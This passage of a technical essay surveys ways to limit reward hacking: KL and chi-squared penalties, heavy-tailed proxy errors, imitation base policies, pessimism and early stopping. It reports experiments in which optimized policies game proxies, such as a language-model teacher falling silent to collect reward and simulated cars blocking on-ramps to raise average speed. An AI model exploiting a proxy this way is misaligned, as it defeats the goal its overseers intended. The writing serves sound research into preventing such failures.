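Suppose the optimizer has a budget of one nat (about 1.44 bits) and *p* is one in a million. It can then raise *a* to about 9.5%, which makes the average error about 9.5. At that point the two terms of the divergence are 1.09 and −0.09, which add up to the budget. A quantilizer with the same divergence keeps the top 37% of the base distribution, and its average error is at most 0.0001 × 2.72, or less than 0.0003.

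Whether an optimizer uses its budget this way depends on how much proxy reward it gains. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each action's base probability by e^(R/β), then rescales, where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a proxy overrates the one-in-a-million failure by 100 points and rates all other actions equally. The optimizer then chooses the failure about 0.015% of the time with β = 20, 2.2% with β = 10, and 99.8% with β = 5. A developer who gradually weakens the penalty may therefore see almost no failures before they quickly become the most common outcome.

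A KL penalty works much better when failing states are only slightly cheaper than ordinary ones. Skipping the fan in the 100-cell room saves one cent. If β is also one cent, the planner raises the probability of skipping it by a factor of about e, from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000. So even a mild penalty can prevent failures that occur at ordinary values of the coarse variable.

Adding random noise to the scores has a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version of best-of-n that does this. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, ordinary best-of-n chooses answers that are more and more overrated as n grows. With noise, the average overrating approaches a fixed limit, σᵣ²/σ, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the errors and σ is the amount of noise. If these are 10 and 20, the limit is 5 points, but the chosen answer then has a higher proxy score than a random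 one only about 64% of the time. The limit also depends on the bell curve, which makes large errors very rare. An error of 100 would be ten standard deviations from the mean and far rarer than one in a million.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The protection a KL penalty gives depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that an optimizer can raise the average of such a distribution arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

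In the proof, the optimizer picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average, because an outcome above t occurs a fraction c/t of the time. To see what it costs, take c = 10 and compare a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ (figures added here for illustration):

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
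|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the proxy has a heavy tail, the optimizer gets the same increase with almost no penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme outcomes. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, the proxy's average can grow without limit while the true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although optimization here only fails to improve the true value, rather than doing great harm.

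They also prove that if the errors and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every true value. For example, suppose the true value follows a bell curve, and the proxy has fairly large errors for ordinary options but none for very good or very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to ordinary options with large positive errors. As the optimizer selects for higher scores, the expected true value returns to the average.

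To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. The distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was less clear, but still consistent with a light tail. They also searched for strings with high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so this failure would be a very inefficient use of the allowed divergence.

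These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for those two models but don't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 texts has about a 1.6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure, and the deliberate search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists. An outcome with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will not occur by chance during training, so an optimizer would need some other way to find it.

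Light tails don't guarantee success either, since Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall when they optimized against their reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in such models are not independent of the true value. They note that capping the reward can rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can also distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards and losses would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

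### When the base policy is an imitation

A chatbot's base policy is usually a model that predicts human text, and it imitates people imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator's training data doesn't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that takes the action once in 1,000 times can have zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

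Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. Both fit all the data equally well, because the event has never happened before.
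3. If describing the switch takes 50 extra bits of program, the imitator has to give the second hypothesis at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the first.
4. An optimizer can therefore wait for the event and then switch, at a one-time cost of roughly 50 bits, or 35 nats. It can go on pursuing reward indefinitely without paying any more.

The bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes new events harder to describe, which increases the penalty for a switch, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They add that makers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

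They also trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher who earns reward when a student's replies sound positive. An untrained copy of Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program treated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time.

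Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several silences, the base model predicts more of them, so further silence adds little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the amount per token. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

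Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. This supports their claim that imitators tend not to rule out simple behaviour. As they acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The silence also wasn't dangerous, but the result shows that an optimizer can completely change behaviour with only a small divergence.

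### Chi-squared penalties

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. This is the average of π(a)/P(a) − 1 over actions drawn from the new policy, where π(a) and P(a) are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to action a. Because χ² uses the ratio itself and KL uses its logarithm, χ² penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily. Raising an action's probability a millionfold instead of a thousandfold doubles the logarithm but multiplies the ratio by 1,000.

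We can compare these limits by setting each to the amount of departure of a quantilizer that keeps the top 37% of the base distribution. An optimizer that tries to make the one-in-a-million failure as likely as possible can then reach:

| Limit on departure | Probability of the failure | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 2.72 times as likely | 0.0000027 | 0.00027 |
| χ² at most 1.72 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
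| KL at most 1 nat | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| Total variation at most 0.63 | 0.63 | 63 |

Total variation is the share of probability that the optimizer moves. Cohen and colleagues show that an optimizer with a limit on total variation raises the probability of only the actions it rates highest. This is bad if those actions are harmful, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

The χ² penalty also comes with a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

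true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 6.25, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.5)/0.8 = 0.625. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the base. A developer can calculate the bound without measuring the new policy's true reward, but has to know r.

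Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalizing unusual states, not only unusual actions. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. This raises a penalty on states much more than a penalty on actions. States are harder to compare than actions, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's.

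Another simulation used average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. An optimizer raised the average by blocking the on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. As in the room with one hot cell, the average was good but the distribution was very uneven.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better, and the penalty on states covers the actions taken in them as well:

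| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

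Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in every setting. The χ² penalty on states did better than the usual KL penalty in all five settings, though only slightly for the chatbot, where penalties on states and actions are equivalent. The change from actions to states mattered more in the glucose simulation, where a KL penalty on states scored −48.9. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

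### Pessimism

All these penalties depend on a single base distribution. A pessimistic optimizer instead considers several plausible models and relies on the least favourable one. For example, a planner that scores each plan by the least favourable interpretation of "keep the room at 70°F" will run the fan, because heating a single cell satisfies only the interpretation about the room's average temperature.

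Cohen and colleagues fix the imitator by making it pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns. Suppose one hypothesis assigns actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes action A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

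If the true description of the people is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people, so it can never do something they would never do. The requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

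A method that needs less computation penalizes answers that look unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n with random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate another on familiar examples and treats a large error as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In tests with up to 512 answers from a small language model, combining this signal with the reward model did better than either alone for most values of n. The combination also resisted reward hacking better than a χ²-based method, and adding the χ² method to it made little difference.

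Pessimism fails when all the plausible models overrate the same state, which can easily happen if they were trained on similar data. In the tests of machine-learned potentials for atoms, all three models sometimes made the same error, so using the most pessimistic prediction would not have exposed it.

### Stopping early

A designer can also limit an optimizer's departure from the base distribution by stopping it early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) work out when to stop if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so every policy is a point in a high-dimensional space. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction in this space, and the angle θ between those directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

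Optimization first moves in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. When it reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and follow that boundary. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may move against the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues stop optimizing when the next step would raise the proxy at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle they assume between the proxy and the true reward. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half the fastest rate. A step below that threshold is more than 60° away from the proxy's direction, so it could be more than 90° away from a true reward that lies 30° to the other side. Continuing might then lower the true reward. They also derive an objective that selects the policy with the best worst-case result among all policies, not only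 those along one path.

They tested the rule in small simulated worlds with many different proxies. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the world. In most experiments the true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early only lost reward.

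The stopping rule is safe only if θ is at least as large as the true angle. If θ is too small, the policy can do as badly as one without a stopping rule. A developer can estimate θ from expert judgements, which partly answers the argument by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But those judgements can miss rare errors, so a cautious developer has to allow for a larger angle and give up more reward.

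*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, for methods such as best-of-n and under certain assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. If it rises and then falls, a developer can search for the peak efficiently, because a decline means the peak has passed. The search still requires some way to measure the true reward.

### The price of staying close

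These methods sacrifice more performance when the best solutions are further from the base distribution. In the glucose simulation, the χ² penalty on states achieved about 86% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty tried achieved only about a fifth. The base policy there was presumably much further from the best way of managing lockdowns, so penalizing departure from it sacrificed more performance.

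A designer must also decide how strong to make the penalty. To choose q for a quantilizer, the designer should know the average error under the base distribution, but this average is hard to measure when failures are rare. Armstrong objects that parameters such as q, unlike model splintering, give no guidance about when to be careful.

None of these methods helps if failures are already common in the base distribution. If people skip the fan 1% of the time to save money, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can skip it every time and still satisfy its bound. The base distribution can also get worse over time. Suppose developers use each trained model as the base for the next round and allow the probability of any action to rise tenfold per round. After six rounds, a one-in-a-million failure can become certain, even though every round stayed within its limit. Developers can avoid this by always measuring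 departure from the original base, but then each new round has less room to improve.

Even a trustworthy base distribution can't separate bad ideas from good new ones, because both are rare under it. For example, a strong penalty for leaving known structures could have prevented chemists from discovering the unusually stable compound of magnesium, boron and carbon. They could safely search without such a penalty because they could check the result afterwards.
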